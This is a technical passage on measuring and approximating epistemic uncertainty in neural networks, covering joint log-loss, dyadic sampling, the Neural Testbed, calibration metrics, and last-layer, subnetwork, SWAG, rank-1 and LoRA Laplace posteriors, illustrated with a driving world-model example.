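The joint probability of several outcomes is calculated by multiplying the probabilities within each sample, then averaging the products across samples. Averaging first would lose the dependence between outcomes. In the earlier crash example, if ten weight settings all give a 10 per cent risk, the chance of ten identical trips without a crash is 35 per cent. If one setting gives a 100 per cent risk and the other nine give zero, the chance is 90 per cent. After one safe trip, the risk falls to zero in the second case but stays at 10 per cent in the first.

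### What joint loss guarantees about decisions

*Epistemic Neural Networks* states two theorems informally. According to the first, for some decision problem, a model with small expected marginal log-loss can choose actions that do no better than random guessing. According to the second, for any decision problem, a model with small expected joint log-loss leads to near-optimal expected reward.

The proof of the first theorem uses a bet in which a player guesses two labels of the same drawing, each either rabbit or duck, and wins 1 if exactly one guess is right. If the labels are certain to match, guessing rabbit once and duck once always wins. Under a model that treats the labels as independent, every pair of guesses has an expected reward of 0.5, so a player who relies on it picks at random and wins half the time. In the version with τ labels, a random guesser's average reward is 1 − 1/τ,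 or 0.9 for ten labels. The theorem therefore proves that marginal loss can miss something decisive, but it doesn't show that the resulting loss of reward is always large.

Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, developed the wider case for joint predictions, covering combinatorial choices, sequential predictions and bandits, in which an agent repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs. The formal version of the second theorem bounds the lost reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, by

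√(2 · KL(P ‖ P̂)),

where P is the exact posterior's joint prediction and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log-loss from using P̂ in place of P. Limiting the loss of reward to 0.1 takes a divergence of at most 0.005 nats, and above 0.5 nats the bound says nothing.

Nobody can compute P for a large network, so testers can measure a method's joint log-loss but not how far it is from the optimum. They can still use the loss to rank methods, because the optimum is the same for all of them. The theorem also gives a guarantee only about expected reward, which is weaker than the simultaneous bound on all errors that safety proofs need.

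### Dyadic sampling

Joint loss can fail to detect lost uncertainty when test inputs are drawn at random. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bag of coins, each with its own unknown bias. A method that predicts independent fair tosses gives the right probability for any single toss, but it can never learn which coins favour heads. A test can expose this only by tossing the same coin more than once. With 1,000 coins and ten random draws, a repeat occurs only about 4 per cent of the time, so the method scores almost as well as exact inference.

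High-dimensional inputs behave like a very large bag of coins, because two random inputs are rarely related. In logistic regression with five or more dimensions, even 10,000 inputs per batch did not produce a factor-of-two gap between the optimal predictor and one that always predicted 50:50.

Dyadic sampling makes informative repeats likely:

1. Draw two anchor inputs at random.
2. Build a batch of τ = 10 inputs by picking one of the two anchors at random each time.
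3. Score the joint prediction for the ten outcomes.
4. Repeat with new anchors and average.

With this scheme, ten inputs were enough to separate the two predictors as the dimension grew. The scheme needs at least two anchors because a method that ignores its input and assumes one shared bias for every coin would get the best possible score on repeats of one coin, even though it wrongly links unrelated coins. A second anchor makes that mistake detectable. Osband and colleagues argue that more anchors should add little in most problems, because the means and the covariances between pairs of inputs fully determine a Gaussian process.

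They call the scheme a heuristic and concede that a method could do well on it but badly on the full joint distribution. A method could also exploit exact repeats by learning to recognise duplicates. The same group therefore also tested randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image in *Epistemic Neural Networks*. Losses rose for all methods, but their relative performance changed little. For a world model, the natural equivalent is a batch of slightly varied transitions around two state–action pairs. A model that is uncertain about the grip on one icy bend should predict that several attempts at it will either all slide far or all slide little.

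### The Neural Testbed

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) introduces a benchmark in which the true probabilities are known. A random neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units generates yes-or-no labels for two-dimensional inputs. Each method trains on between 1 and 1,000 examples at one of three noise levels. It is then scored on batches of one input and of ten by the average of log(p/p̂), where p is the true probability of the observed labels and p̂ is the method's. Even exact inference would not score zero, because it would not have full knowledge of the generating network.

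The table gives the results. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. Lower is better in every column except accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Loss, one input | Joint loss, ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout kept on at prediction time | 0.793 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
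| Variational inference (Bayes by Backprop) | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel (a network that generates another's weights) | 0.793 | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.790 | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Posterior sampling with small batches | 0.796 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The first three score columns barely vary, while joint loss varies by almost a third. The deep ensemble, the usual reference, hardly improves on a single network. Adding a prior function, a fixed random network that each member adds to its output, keeps the members' predictions different where data are scarce and closes most of the gap to posterior sampling. A tester with little data should therefore check the reference's joint loss before trusting it.

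Osband and colleagues then used the methods, apart from posterior sampling, which took too much computation, to choose among 1,000 actions with 50-dimensional descriptions. Over 50,000 steps, the reward each method missed correlated strongly with its joint loss on the Testbed, but not significantly with its marginal loss. The ranking by joint loss also held when they changed the generating network's width or activation function. The Testbed's problems are small classification tasks without dynamics, and its generator matches the architecture of the tested networks, so it works best as a first filter. There is little reason to use a method that fails it in a world model. A later version raised the input dimension to as much as 100, and the epinet, a small add-on network, also did well on it.

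### Why calibration scores can mislead

ECE sorts predictions into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. The result depends on the choice of bins. More seriously, ECE uses only the averaged prediction, so it ignores how much the weight settings disagree. A model that predicts a 1 per cent crash risk for every trip, when 1 per cent of trips end in a crash, has an ECE of zero and an accuracy of 99 per cent, and has learned nothing about which trips are dangerous. Good calibration on familiar data is also a weak guide to behaviour on changed data, as Gillis and Trappenberg note.

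Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, argue that the common scores are flawed, rest on poor measures of uncertainty, or measure predictive ability instead. They score the variance itself, taking the class with the highest average probability for each image and computing the variance of that class's probability across samples. They then use AUROC to test whether this variance is higher on wrong predictions than on right ones, and higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. The second test leaves out familiar images that were misclassified, because high variance on those is desirable.

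Their ImageNet results show how far the two kinds of score can diverge. Dropout's log predictive score was −0.965, close to the other two methods' −0.961 and −0.963. But its variance separated right from wrong predictions no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.500, while the others reached about 0.81. The log score barely reflected this failure, even though Wilson and colleagues designed it to take each method's variance into account.

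The variance score measures only order, and the result can depend on how the tester summarises the spread. On the CIFAR-100 images, one sampling method had an AUROC of 0.29 with variance and 0.60 with mutual information, although the two measures usually gave similar results.

### A short protocol

1. Compare the reference with an independent copy of itself, and check its joint loss. Differences between the cheaper method and the reference that are no larger than those between the two copies mean little.
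2. To find an error of scale, compute the median variance ratio and the coverage for each kind of situation. If the ratio is about 0.25 everywhere, doubling σ corrects it. If it varies, no single multiplier will.
3. To find an error of order, compute the rank correlation with actual error and the AUROC on unfamiliar inputs, then inspect the largest errors one by one. Rescaling cannot repair a failure here.
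4. To choose between methods, compare joint log-loss under dyadic sampling. It responds to errors of both kinds, so a poor score calls for steps 2 and 3 to locate the cause.
5. Use accuracy, marginal loss and ECE only to check that the cheaper method has not damaged the model's ordinary predictions.

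## Putting a posterior on the last layer

Deep ensembles and long sampling runs require so much computation because they vary every weight in the network. A method that requires far less takes one trained network, freezes every layer except the last, and computes a posterior over only the last layer's weights. It needs no retraining, and for a billion-weight model it reduces the covariance from a billion weights to a few thousand. But it ignores uncertainty about the weights in the frozen layers.

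### The Laplace approximation

Training a network with weight decay amounts to minimising

L(θ) = −log P(D | θ) − log P(θ),

which is the negative logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant. The Laplace approximation replaces L with a quadratic function around the trained weights θ̂. At a minimum the slope is zero, so only the curvature remains:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The posterior is proportional to e^(−L), so under this approximation it is a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. A single weight with a curvature of 100 has a standard deviation of 0.1. With a curvature of 1, the standard deviation is 1.

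Training usually stops short of an exact minimum, and there the curvature can be negative in some directions, which makes H⁻¹ useless as a covariance. Linearising the network avoids this. For small changes in the weights, the prediction changes roughly in proportion:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ̂) + J(x) · (θ − θ̂),

where J(x) is the gradient of the prediction with respect to every weight. Suppose the observations have Gaussian noise of variance σ², and the prior is a Gaussian with precision λ, the inverse of its variance. The curvature of the linearised model is then

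H = λI + (1/σ²) Σᵢ J(xᵢ) J(xᵢ)ᵀ,

which is always positive, and the epistemic variance of a prediction is

Var(x) = J(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ J(x).

This variance describes only weights near θ̂, in one low-loss region, and storing H for a billion weights still takes about 2 exabytes.

### Freezing everything but the last layer

Many networks end in a linear layer. The layers before it, the trunk, turn an input x into a list of d features φ(x), and the prediction is φ(x) · w, where w holds the last layer's weights. The prediction is already linear in w, so this layer needs no linearisation. If the noise is Gaussian with known variance, the Gaussian posterior over w is exact for a frozen trunk. Let Φ be the matrix with one row of features per training example. Then

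Σ = (λI + ΦᵀΦ/σ²)⁻¹ and Var(x) = φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x).

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *CLAPS*, derive a version for noise that varies with the input. They divide each example's contribution by its noise variance, so noisy examples constrain the weights less. A simplified form of their procedure follows.

1. Train the network as usual, then freeze it.
2. Run the training set through the trunk once and collect the features φ(xᵢ).
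3. Add φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ/σ² to a running total, which makes it unnecessary to store the features.
4. Hold back part of the training data. For each candidate λ, add λI to the total from the rest, invert the matrix, and measure how likely the held-back outcomes are under the resulting predictions.
5. Keep the best λ and recompute Σ from all the training data.

With 4,096 features, Σ has 4,096² ≈ 16.8 million entries and takes up about 67 MB at 4 bytes each. Inverting it takes a second or less on a modern GPU. Each prediction then needs about 17 million extra multiplications, under 2 per cent of the roughly one billion in a pass through a billion-weight network. A model that predicts many quantities can use one matrix for all of them if they have the same noise variance and prior, but a latent state with 1,000 components and a separate noise level for each would need 1,000 matrices, or 67 GB.

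### Two features, and a scene the trunk misreads

Suppose the trunk of the driving model outputs only two features, and 100 training examples from summer roads all have φ = (1, 0). With λ = σ = 1, the curvature is 101 in the first direction and 1 in the second, so

Σ = [[1/101, 0], [0, 1]].

A new scene with φ = (1, 0) has a variance of about 0.01. A scene with φ = (0, 1), a direction the training data never covered, has a variance of 1, so its standard deviation is ten times as large. A scene in between, with φ = (0.6, 0.8), has a variance of 0.64.

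The variance of 1 in the unseen direction comes entirely from the choice of λ. With λ = 0.1, it would be 10, while the variance in the seen direction would only rise from 0.0099 to 0.0100. Held-back summer drives would fit both settings almost equally well, so tuning λ in step 4 can barely separate them. Even after careful tuning, the reported uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends largely on an assumed value of λ.

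A worse problem arises if the trunk maps an icy road to (1, 0). The trunk didn't need to distinguish ice from wet asphalt to fit the summer data, so it may give both the same features. The icy scene then gets a variance of 0.01, as if the model had seen 100 examples of it. This is called feature collapse, where inputs that differ in ways that matter end up with the same features. No choice of λ can fix this, because the formula uses only φ(x). More summer driving data makes the false confidence worse.

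It is hard to predict how often this happens. Wilson and colleagues review evidence that trained networks compress their inputs strongly by the final layer, where the features vary along at most a tenth as many dimensions as the layer has. In their own networks, they also found many directions along which the final features were close to zero. These unused directions keep roughly their prior variance, so the method can flag an unfamiliar input if the trunk moves it into one of them, but misses it if the trunk moves it towards familiar features. A developer with a simulator can test for this by generating icy scenes and comparing their features with the nearest ones from training.

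Some methods try to prevent feature collapse during training. The spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP) limits how far each layer can distort distances between inputs, so that different inputs should keep different features. This does not always help. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested whether their uncertainty was higher on unfamiliar images, in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*. On photographs of house numbers, SNGP had an AUROC of 0.85 and a plain last-layer posterior had 0.88. On CIFAR-100, whose images look more like the training set, SNGP had 0.52, close to chance, and the plain posterior had 0.62.

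### Why freezing weights lowers the variance

For any direction v in weight space, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(J · v)² ≤ (JᵀH⁻¹J)(vᵀHv),

with equality when v = H⁻¹J. Dividing by vᵀHv turns the variance into a maximum:

JᵀH⁻¹J = max over v of (J · v)² / (vᵀHv).

The linearised model's predictive variance at an input is the maximum of a ratio over directions v in weight space. The numerator measures how much the prediction shifts when the weights move along v, and the denominator measures how much that move worsens the fit to the data and the prior. The variance is large if some change in the weights alters the prediction a lot while barely worsening the fit. Freezing a weight forces its entry in v to be zero, which leaves a smaller set of directions to maximise over, so the variance can fall or stay the same but never rise. A last-layer posterior freezes all the earlier weights,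 so at the same prior and curvature it never has a higher variance than the full linearised model on any input.

Freezing weights can remove much of the variance. For example, with two weights, H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and an input with J = (1, −1), the direction v = (1, −1) maximizes (J·v)²/(vᵀHv) and gives a variance of 4/2 = 2. With the second weight frozen, the only direction left is (1, 0), which gives 1/2 = 0.5. The variance falls to a quarter and the interval becomes half as wide.

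For an input with J = (2, 1), however, the best direction is (1, 0), so the variance is 2 whether or not the second weight is frozen. The full model is equally uncertain about these two inputs, but after freezing, their variances differ by a factor of four. No single multiplier can correct both, and in general freezing can also change how inputs rank by uncertainty. The full linearised model may detect the icy road that the last layer misses, because J includes the gradients of earlier layers, where the icy and wet scenes may still differ.

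### Comparing the last layer with the full network

Wilson and colleagues tested whether putting a posterior on only the last layer is worse in practice, starting with theory. They measured model quality by the Bayes free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the training data, averaged over its prior, so lower is better. They calculated it for networks with random weights as the layer widths and the number of training examples grow in fixed proportion.

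If the layer width far exceeds the number of training examples, the last-layer and fully linearised models both approach the best possible value, given a suitable λ and enough noise-free signal in the assumed model. If the dataset is much larger than the width, only the fully linearised model can do so. Large models are often in the second case. For example, a last layer with 4,096 features trained on 10 million transitions has about 2,400 examples per feature.

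Wilson and colleagues attribute this gap to random initialisation. When they trained small networks on synthetic, image and tabular data, the last layer's free energy started higher than the full model's but ended lower. This is a reasonable argument about model fit but a weak one about safety, because free energy is computed on the training data and doesn't directly measure the variance on an unfamiliar input. Their theorem also assumes that the training targets are random numbers unrelated to the inputs, and they acknowledge that their assumptions prevent a direct connection to networks trained on realistic data.

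Their experiments sample from either posterior by starting the free weights at a random point around the trained ones and running gradient descent until the linearised model fits the training targets or, for classifiers, the network's own outputs. In the two-feature example, this would bring the first weight to the same value every time and leave the second at its random starting point. Repeating the procedure gives a set of models whose predictions differ only where the data do not constrain them.

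The last-layer posterior had the better average log-likelihood on seven of nine tabular regression datasets, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs. Wilson and colleagues also compared the two methods on eight image-classification tasks, usually with ten samples each, and against ensembles of ten networks where computation allowed. The table gives the AUROC of the predictive variance for five of the tasks, first for detecting wrong predictions and then for detecting unfamiliar images.

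| Training images and network | Wrong predictions: full | Last layer | Ensemble | Unfamiliar images: full | Last layer | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, ResNet9 | 0.921 | 0.919 | 0.925 | 0.977 | 0.965 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 0.906 | 0.922 | 0.920 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 0.770 | 0.826 | 0.783 | 0.792 | 0.838 | 0.797 |
| SVHN (house numbers), ResNet50 | 0.910 | 0.915 | 0.847 | 0.922 | 0.904 | 0.925 |
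| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.813 | 0.811 | not run | 0.796 | 0.773 | not run |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that ensembles performed best overall and that neither linearised method was consistently better than the other. Ensembles did not always lead, however. On CIFAR-100, for example, the last layer scored higher than the ensembles on both tests. On CIFAR-10, the last layer took 34 seconds, the full linearised model about seven and a half minutes, and the ensemble almost 48 hours.

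The full model did have a small advantage on unfamiliar images, the case that matters most for safety. With mutual information in place of variance, it scored higher on every task except ImageNet, the largest dataset, and its average advantage across all eight tasks was 1.8 per cent.

The language-model test used GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, which Wilson and colleagues fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The AUROC for detecting wrong predictions was 0.842 for the full model and 0.823 for the last layer. Wilson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these scores, but with five runs and standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.025, a real gap of a few hundredths remains possible. The full model took 2.55 hours and 71 GB of memory, and the last layer took 0.26 hours and 21 GB. Two-way sentiment classification is also a very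 different task from that of a world model that predicts thousands of physical quantities.

### How equal rankings can hide lost variance

These results are compatible with the proof that freezing lowers the variance, because AUROC ignores scale and would be the same if the last-layer variance were a tenth of the full variance on every input. Wilson and colleagues tuned the scale of the variance before computing the scores that depend on it. For the image log-likelihoods they used 2,000 held-out examples, and for the regression tasks they minimised the calibration error on validation data.

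The settings they used suggest that the last layer needed more spread. Its starting scale was 10 to 100 times that of the full model in seven of the eight image tasks, and the same on ImageNet. In a one-dimensional regression example, they used a prior variance of 2,000 for the last layer and 200 for the full model.

The experiments therefore support using a last-layer posterior to decide which predictions to trust, as in methods that discard predictions above an uncertainty threshold. They provide much less support for using it in a bound of the form β · σ, because a scale tuned on familiar data may be wrong on unfamiliar data. Wilson and colleagues suggest that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves. That is plausible for these image tasks, where the trunk evidently gave many unfamiliar images different features from the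 training images, but it would not hold if the trunk gave an icy road the same features as a wet one.

### Restoring some of the earlier layers' uncertainty

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues take the opposite view, that last-layer posteriors underestimate uncertainty because they ignore the earlier layers. Their remedy keeps the last layer's small matrix but changes its prior. For each training example, they compute the gradient of the prediction with respect to the earlier weights, then fit a matrix A that predicts this gradient from the final features. The new variance is

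Var(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ/σ² + (I + AᵀA)⁻¹)⁻¹ φ(x).

With A = 0, this is the ordinary last-layer formula with λ = 1. Since AᵀA can only add to the prior variance, the new variance is never lower than the old one. If the two-feature dataset also contained one example in the second direction, the variance there would fall from 1 to 0.5. If AᵀA also added 3 to the prior variance in that direction, the variance would be 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8.

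The guarantee covers only the comparison with a plain last layer. The result may still be far from the variance of the full linearised model, because the gradients of an unfamiliar input may not follow the fitted relationship. The fit also requires training features that cover every direction. If trained features are nearly confined to a few directions, as Wilson and colleagues report, the estimate of A is least reliable in the unused directions, where the variance matters most. The method also can't repair feature collapse, because two scenes with the same φ(x) still get the same variance.

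To reduce computation further, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues estimate the matrices from a random subset of the training data. On small regression tasks, 40 per cent of the data gave almost the same results as all of it. They also prove a bound on the error that doesn't grow with the size of the full dataset, but with 4,096 features and a failure probability of 5 per cent, the theorem requires a subset of at least 36 billion examples. The evidence that subsampling works in practice therefore comes from the experiments.

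### Variational last layers

Harrison, Willes and Snoek proposed variational Bayesian last layers in 2024. Instead of computing the posterior after training, this method learns a Gaussian over the last layer's weights, with mean w̄ and covariance S, while the rest of the network trains. For a regression problem with n examples, the loss for one example is

(y − w̄ · φ)²/(2σ²) + φᵀSφ/(2σ²) + KL(q ‖ p)/n + ½ log σ²,

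up to a constant, where q is the learned Gaussian and p is the prior. The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second penalises variance on the training data, and the KL term stops the covariance from shrinking too far from the prior. A prediction still takes a single pass, with a cost that grows with the square of the number of features.

If the trunk and the noise level are fixed, minimising this loss over a full covariance gives back the formula for Σ above. Any benefit must therefore come from training the trunk and the posterior together. The method is less convenient for an existing billion-weight model, because the developer has to fine-tune or retrain it. The loss also has no term that keeps the features of unfamiliar inputs away from those of familiar ones, so it offers no direct protection against feature collapse.

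Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues compared the three versions on small problems. The wheel bandit in the table is a decision task where the best action gives a high reward only in a small region, which is hard to find without good uncertainty estimates. Regret here is the reward an agent missed divided by the reward a random agent missed. They copied the variational method's bandit results from that method's original paper, so that comparison is less controlled than the others.

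| Test | Plain last layer | With earlier-layer correction | Variational last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength, negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 3.39 | 3.10 | 3.19 |
| Telling white wines from the red ones used in training, AUROC | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Wheel bandit, easiest version, regret | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Wheel bandit, hardest version, regret | 55.8 | 21.8 | 24.4 |

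The correction improved on the plain last layer in every test, but the variational method did about as well without using the earlier layers' gradients. Training the last layer differently may therefore matter as much as adding those gradients.

Much of the apparent conflict with Wilson and colleagues comes from the choice of test. The bandit agent draws its actions from the posterior, so it explores too little if the variance is too small, whereas Wilson and colleagues used scores that ignore the scale of the variance, or adjusted that scale beforehand. The wine result is harder to explain this way, because the correction raised AUROC from 0.88 to 0.96, which means it also improved the ranking of the uncertainties. On CIFAR-10 images AUROC rose less, from 0.62 to 0.65 against CIFAR-100 and from 0.88 to 0.91 against house numbers.

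## Putting a posterior on a subnetwork or a low-rank subspace

The last layer is one choice of which weights to vary. A subnetwork posterior varies individual weights from any layer and freezes the rest. A low-rank posterior lets many weights vary, but only together, along a few directions. For a billion-weight model, a full covariance over 40,000 chosen weights takes 40,000² × 4 bytes = 6.4 GB, and 20 directions take 20 × 10⁹ × 4 bytes = 80 GB. Both are practical, but they can overestimate or underestimate the uncertainty, depending on what they leave out.

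### Selecting a subnetwork

Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, proposed the following procedure.

1. Train the network as usual.
2. Estimate the variance of each weight separately, and keep the S weights with the highest variances.
3. Compute the curvature matrix H_S of the linearised model over those weights, and invert it.
4. Predict with the full network, and report the variance J_S(x)ᵀ H_S⁻¹ J_S(x), where J_S holds the gradients of the kept weights.

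The selection rule comes from the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Finding the subset whose posterior is closest to the full one would mean comparing an enormous number of subsets. If the weights are assumed independent, the squared distance is the sum of the variances of the frozen weights, so keeping the weights with the largest variances minimises it. This assumption affects only the selection, because H_S includes the correlations among the kept weights.

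The variances in step 2 also need an approximation. The usual one, described in *Laplace Redux* (2021), inverts each diagonal entry of the curvature matrix separately. On an image classifier, this selected weights attached to units that never activated on the training data. These weights keep their full prior variance because the data don't constrain them. Daxberger and colleagues judged that they barely affect the network, so they took the variances from SWAG (described below), which disregards such weights. That is reasonable for familiar images. In a world model, a unit that never activates on summer roads might activate on ice, and the excluded weights would then contribute the uncertainty that matters.

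Freezing weights lowers the variance at a fixed prior, as the previous section showed. To compensate, Daxberger and colleagues multiply the prior precision by S/D, where S is the number of kept weights and D is the total number. Keeping 40,000 weights out of a billion therefore makes the prior variance of each kept weight 25,000 times as large. This restores the prior's overall contribution if the kept weights have typical gradients, but it can overshoot or undershoot on any single input.

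### What the subnetwork experiments found

The only direct comparison with a last-layer posterior used a 2,600-weight network on a one-dimensional regression task with a gap in the data. Subnetworks with 50, 3 and 1 per cent of the weights preserved more of the full posterior's uncertainty than the last layer did. But the last-layer baseline took its covariance from the full network's matrix, with the original prior, while the smallest subnetwork had a prior variance 100 times as large. The advantage may therefore come partly from the prior. Weight selection also helped, since at small sizes the selected weights preserved more uncertainty than random ones with the same prior.

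On tabular data, a posterior over a subnetwork of a larger network generally beat a full posterior over a smaller network when both covered the same number of weights. Daxberger and colleagues chose datasets where performance depends heavily on uncertainty, and they report that adding uncertainty made predictions worse on most other common ones.

The image experiments used ResNet-18 and kept 42,438 of its 11.2 million weights in the subnetwork. The covariance of those weights takes up 7.2 GB. The table gives the average log-likelihood, where higher is better. Always assigning 10 per cent to each of the ten classes would score −2.30.

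| Method | Upright digits | Digits rotated 90° | Clean CIFAR-10 | Most corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | −0.01 | −7.18 | −0.46 | −3.03 |
| Diagonal Laplace | −0.04 | −7.32 | −0.50 | −3.20 |
| SWAG | −0.01 | −5.63 | −0.48 | −2.31 |
| Ensemble of five | −0.01 | −6.39 | −0.21 | −1.88 |
| Random subnetwork | −0.01 | −6.46 | −0.43 | −2.82 |
| Selected subnetwork | −0.07 | −3.35 | −0.27 | −1.47 |

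The selected subnetwork did best on the shifted images in this table, but its probabilities were less accurate than the ensemble's on clean images. On rotated digits it still scored worse than uniform guessing. Part of its advantage therefore comes from being less confident everywhere, which changes the scale of its uncertainty. On a ranking test, separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, the ensemble had an AUROC of 0.91, and Daxberger and colleagues report that the other methods, including theirs, performed about equally. The single network scored 0.86.

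The linearised prediction also needs one backward pass per output. A latent state with 1,000 components would need 1,000 backward passes per predicted step, which is a serious obstacle for a planner that compares many actions.

### Diagonal and Kronecker-factored curvature

A developer can also keep every weight in the posterior and simplify the curvature matrix. The diagonal version stores one number per weight, or 4 GB for a billion weights, and ignores all correlations. For the earlier example with H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], it gives a variance of 1 for both J = (1, −1), where the correct value is 2, and J = (1, 1), where the correct value is 0.67.

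Kronecker-factored curvature, or KFAC, keeps some correlations within each layer. The exact curvature sums the product of aaᵀ and ggᵀ over the training examples, where a is the layer's input and g is the gradient with respect to its output. KFAC averages the two matrices separately and multiplies the averages. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the two matrices take up 134 MB, twice as much as the layer's weights, while a full covariance would need 1.1 petabytes. KFAC ignores correlations between layers, and its estimates can be too high or too low. Wilson and colleagues say that both simplifications hurt performance.

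### SWAG

*A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) introduced SWAG, which starts from a trained network and estimates a covariance from the path that further training takes.

1. Continue training with stochastic gradient descent at a constant, fairly high learning rate.
2. At regular intervals, such as once per epoch, update the running averages of the weights and of their squares.
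3. Store the difference between the current weights and their running average, keeping only the last K differences as the columns of a matrix D.
4. Sample weights from a Gaussian centred on the average, with covariance ½(Σ_diag + DDᵀ/(K − 1)), where Σ_diag holds the variance of each weight along the path.
5. Run the network with each sample and compare or average the predictions.

With K = 20 and a billion weights, the differences take up 80 GB and the two running averages another 8 GB, though none of this has to stay in GPU memory. On CIFAR-100, SWAG had a negative log-likelihood of 0.660 (lower is better), compared with 0.692 for an ensemble of three networks and 0.648 for an ensemble of five. Three separately trained SWAG models together scored 0.618, which suggests that the spread around one solution and the variation between solutions contain different information.

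SWAG fits the posterior's shape well along the directions in which training moved, but Maddox and colleagues warn that it probably understates the variance in random directions. They cite evidence that gradient descent moves mostly in directions of high curvature, where the posterior is narrowest. In a billion-dimensional space, 20 directions capture only about 20 billionths of a random direction's squared length. SWAG's diagonal term covers some of the variance outside those directions, but it halves each weight's measured variance and ignores correlations. The learning rate also affects the scale of the uncertainty.

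SWAG has not become a standard tool. *Bayesian Generative Adversarial Networks via Gaussian Approximation for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2026) describes its practical applications as niche and lists language models and the detection of unfamiliar inputs among them.

### Rank-1 Bayesian networks

*Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) replaces each weight W_ij with W_ij · r_i · s_j, where the vectors r and s are random and W has a single trained value. Training draws r and s, multiplies a layer's inputs by s and its outputs by r, and adjusts W and the distributions of r and s together. The loss is the prediction error plus a penalty for moving those distributions away from their priors. A layer with 16.8 million weights has only 8,192 random quantities.

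Because these distributions have few parameters, the posterior can have several peaks. For ResNet-50, ten peaks increase the number of parameters by 0.4 per cent, while a ten-member ensemble increases it by 900 per cent. On CIFAR-10, performance improved as the number of peaks rose from one to eight and fell at sixteen, possibly because each peak was then trained on fewer new examples per batch. The main experiments used four peaks. On ImageNet, the method had better log-likelihood, accuracy and calibration than a single ResNet-50 and BatchEnsemble, a similar method whose r and s are fixed for each member.

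The restriction is severe because a sample can only rescale whole rows and columns of a weight matrix, and a weight of zero stays at zero. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) instead writes each weight matrix as a product of two thin random matrices, which allows more varied changes. It has no fixed central weight matrix and treats both factors as uncertain from initialisation, so it doesn't suit a developer who already has a trained billion-weight model.

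### Laplace on LoRA adapters

Many developers adapt a large model with LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds the product BA of two thin matrices. If W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096 and the rank is 8, A and B together have 65,536 weights, 0.4 per cent of the 16.8 million in W₀. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) applies the Laplace approximation to these adapter weights only.

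The adapters for LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, had about 6 million weights, and a full covariance over these would still take up 144 TB. Yang and colleagues therefore used KFAC, treating A and B as separate layers. For each layer, one of the two curvature matrices is only 8 by 8, but the other is 4,096 by 4,096, as large as W₀. The algorithm is as follows.

1. Fine-tune the adapters as usual.
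2. Pass the fine-tuning data through the model, and build a low-rank version of each large curvature matrix without ever forming it in full.
3. Choose the prior precision that gives the fine-tuning data the highest approximate probability, which requires no validation set.
4. Linearise the model around the trained adapters, and compute the mean and covariance of its outputs.
5. Sample from that Gaussian and average the resulting probabilities.

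Yang and colleagues tested this on six common-sense reasoning tasks, against baselines that included three separately fine-tuned adapters. They reported much better calibration, including on data from outside the fine-tuning task. The method treats the pretrained weights W₀ as known exactly, so if a developer pretrained a world model on general driving video and then adapted it to one car with LoRA, the posterior would reflect uncertainty about the adaptation and largely miss gaps in the pretraining data.

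Some later methods make only A random. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the resulting covariance over the full weights is low-rank. Every sampled change to a layer's output is then a combination of the eight columns of B, so the layer's random weights add no variance to its output in the 4,088 directions orthogonal to those columns.

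### Adapter posteriors at billions of weights

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and on vision-language models with 2 to 8 billion. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a single learned number, was often competitive on the standard tests. The differences between methods shrank as the fine-tuning set grew.

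This reflects the tests as much as the methods. On ARC-Challenge, a standard task, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2 to 91.8 per cent, so there was little new knowledge to be uncertain about. On Winogrande it raised accuracy from 51 to 76 per cent, but log-loss worsened from 1.66 to 2.61, a sign of overconfidence. Temperature scaling can correct that kind of scale error, but it can't separate ignorance from chance because it produces no disagreement between weight settings.

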